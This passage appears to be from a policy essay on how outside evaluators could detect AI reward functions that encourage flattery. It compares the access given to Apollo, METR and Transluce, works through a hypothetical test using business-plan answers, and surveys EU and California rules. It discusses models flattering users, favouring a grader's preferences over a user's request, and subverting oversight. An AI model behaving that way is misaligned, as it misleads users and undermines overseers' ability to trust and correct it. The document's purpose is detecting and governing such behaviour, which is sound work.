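| What the evaluator needs | Apollo | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward definitions and scores | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
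| Training samples | Yes, where relevant | Yes, from one run | Yes, transcripts from past runs |
| Changes between versions | Partly, through checkpoints and intervention records | Partly, through checkpoints from one run | Partly, through a handful of models |
| User conversations | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| An independent measure of benefit | Not listed | Not listed | Partly, since it can run some of its own tests |

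Items that aren't listed may still be available. OpenAI's general description of the programme mentions source code and technical documentation, either of which might define a reward, and Apollo could hardly judge what training encourages without knowing what it rewarded. Goodfire's description covers model internals and training runs but names none of the five items. At Anthropic, METR's employee-like access may well include rewards, samples and version changes, but the phrase is too general to confirm this.

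In a hypothetical test, an evaluator collects 500 messages in which people describe their own business plans, and writes one candid and one flattering answer to each. The developer scores both answers with the old reward function and the new one. The flattering answer scores higher in 45% of cases under the old function and 62% under the new one. The sampling error on each figure is about two percentage points, so the 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator has learned that the new function favors flattery more often, before anyone trains a model on it.

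This part of the test needs only black-box access to the reward, not to the model. The evaluator submits answers and gets back scores. A developer could allow this without handing over any weights or code.

Some plans deserve praise, so the scores alone don't establish that flattery is wrong. The evaluator therefore asks experienced business owners to judge the plans without knowing who wrote them, and they consider 150 of the 500 good. The new reward is higher for the flattering answer in 310 cases, so at least 160 of those answers praise a plan that the judges thought poor. The owners' judgement has its own errors, but it provides a measure of benefit that is independent of the person who hopes to hear that the plan is brilliant.

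Training samples would show whether the model had begun to exploit this preference, and comparing versions would show when it started. User conversations matter earlier, because the evaluator has to suspect flattery before testing for it, and complaints or unusually grateful messages could raise that suspicion. These conversations are also the hardest item to share. Even the Evaluator Forum's signatories accept exceptions to protect customers' sensitive data. Public collections of conversations could be a substitute, though OpenAI's researchers got less accurate predictions from one than from the company's private data.

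Of OpenAI's four agreements, Apollo's comes closest to meeting this test, because its first report will cover the incentives that training creates. In earlier related work, Apollo and OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning progresses. But Apollo is looking for models that subvert oversight. A model that tells everyone their café will succeed does not subvert oversight, so it could pass the assessment. METR's arrangement at Anthropic may be better suited, if METR chooses to examine ordinary product rewards and has access to them under Anthropic's terms.

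Developers also change rewards often, so a four-month project on selected checkpoints could easily miss a small update. An evaluator who did find a fault in time could warn the company privately, but the company would still decide whether to launch. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its own testers' concerns. A company might take an outsider's warning more seriously if it expected the warning to be published a few weeks later.

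### Researchers and users without an agreement

Most researchers will never work inside a frontier developer, and users see only the finished product. Transluce and the Evaluator Forum's signatories both warn that embedded evaluation can't replace wider outside scrutiny. In the image-cropping case, for example, entrants in a contest open to anyone found harms that Twitter's own staff had not looked for.

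Independent testers have patchy legal protection, since a company can still sue them or close their accounts for breaking its terms of service. Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established good practice to qualify, and the protection should still leave someone liable for harm.

Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers don't know which reporting channels developers offer. A faulty proxy is awkward to report even through a known channel. Someone who finds a security hole can usually demonstrate it with one example, but a single over-generous answer about a business plan proves very little. The evidence is a pattern across many answers, and users rarely see the answers other people get.

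The European Union has gone furthest in protecting outside evaluators, through its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to use independent external evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after launch. Signatories may not retaliate against those evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, and may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

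Signatories to the code must always assess the risk of harmful manipulation. This could include a reward that taught a model to manipulate people on a large scale, but might not include one that taught ordinary flattery. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act is also due to let the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to it. Unlike an embedded evaluator, those experts would not need the developer's invitation.

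California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and disclose how far third parties took part in assessing catastrophic risks from a new model, but they do not have to hire an outside evaluator. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers but gives outside researchers no similar protection.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and it provides for a channel for the public to report them too. Goyal and colleagues explain that the narrow definition centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and that even the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting. A reward signal that makes a chatbot flatter its users would rarely qualify, however many people it affected.
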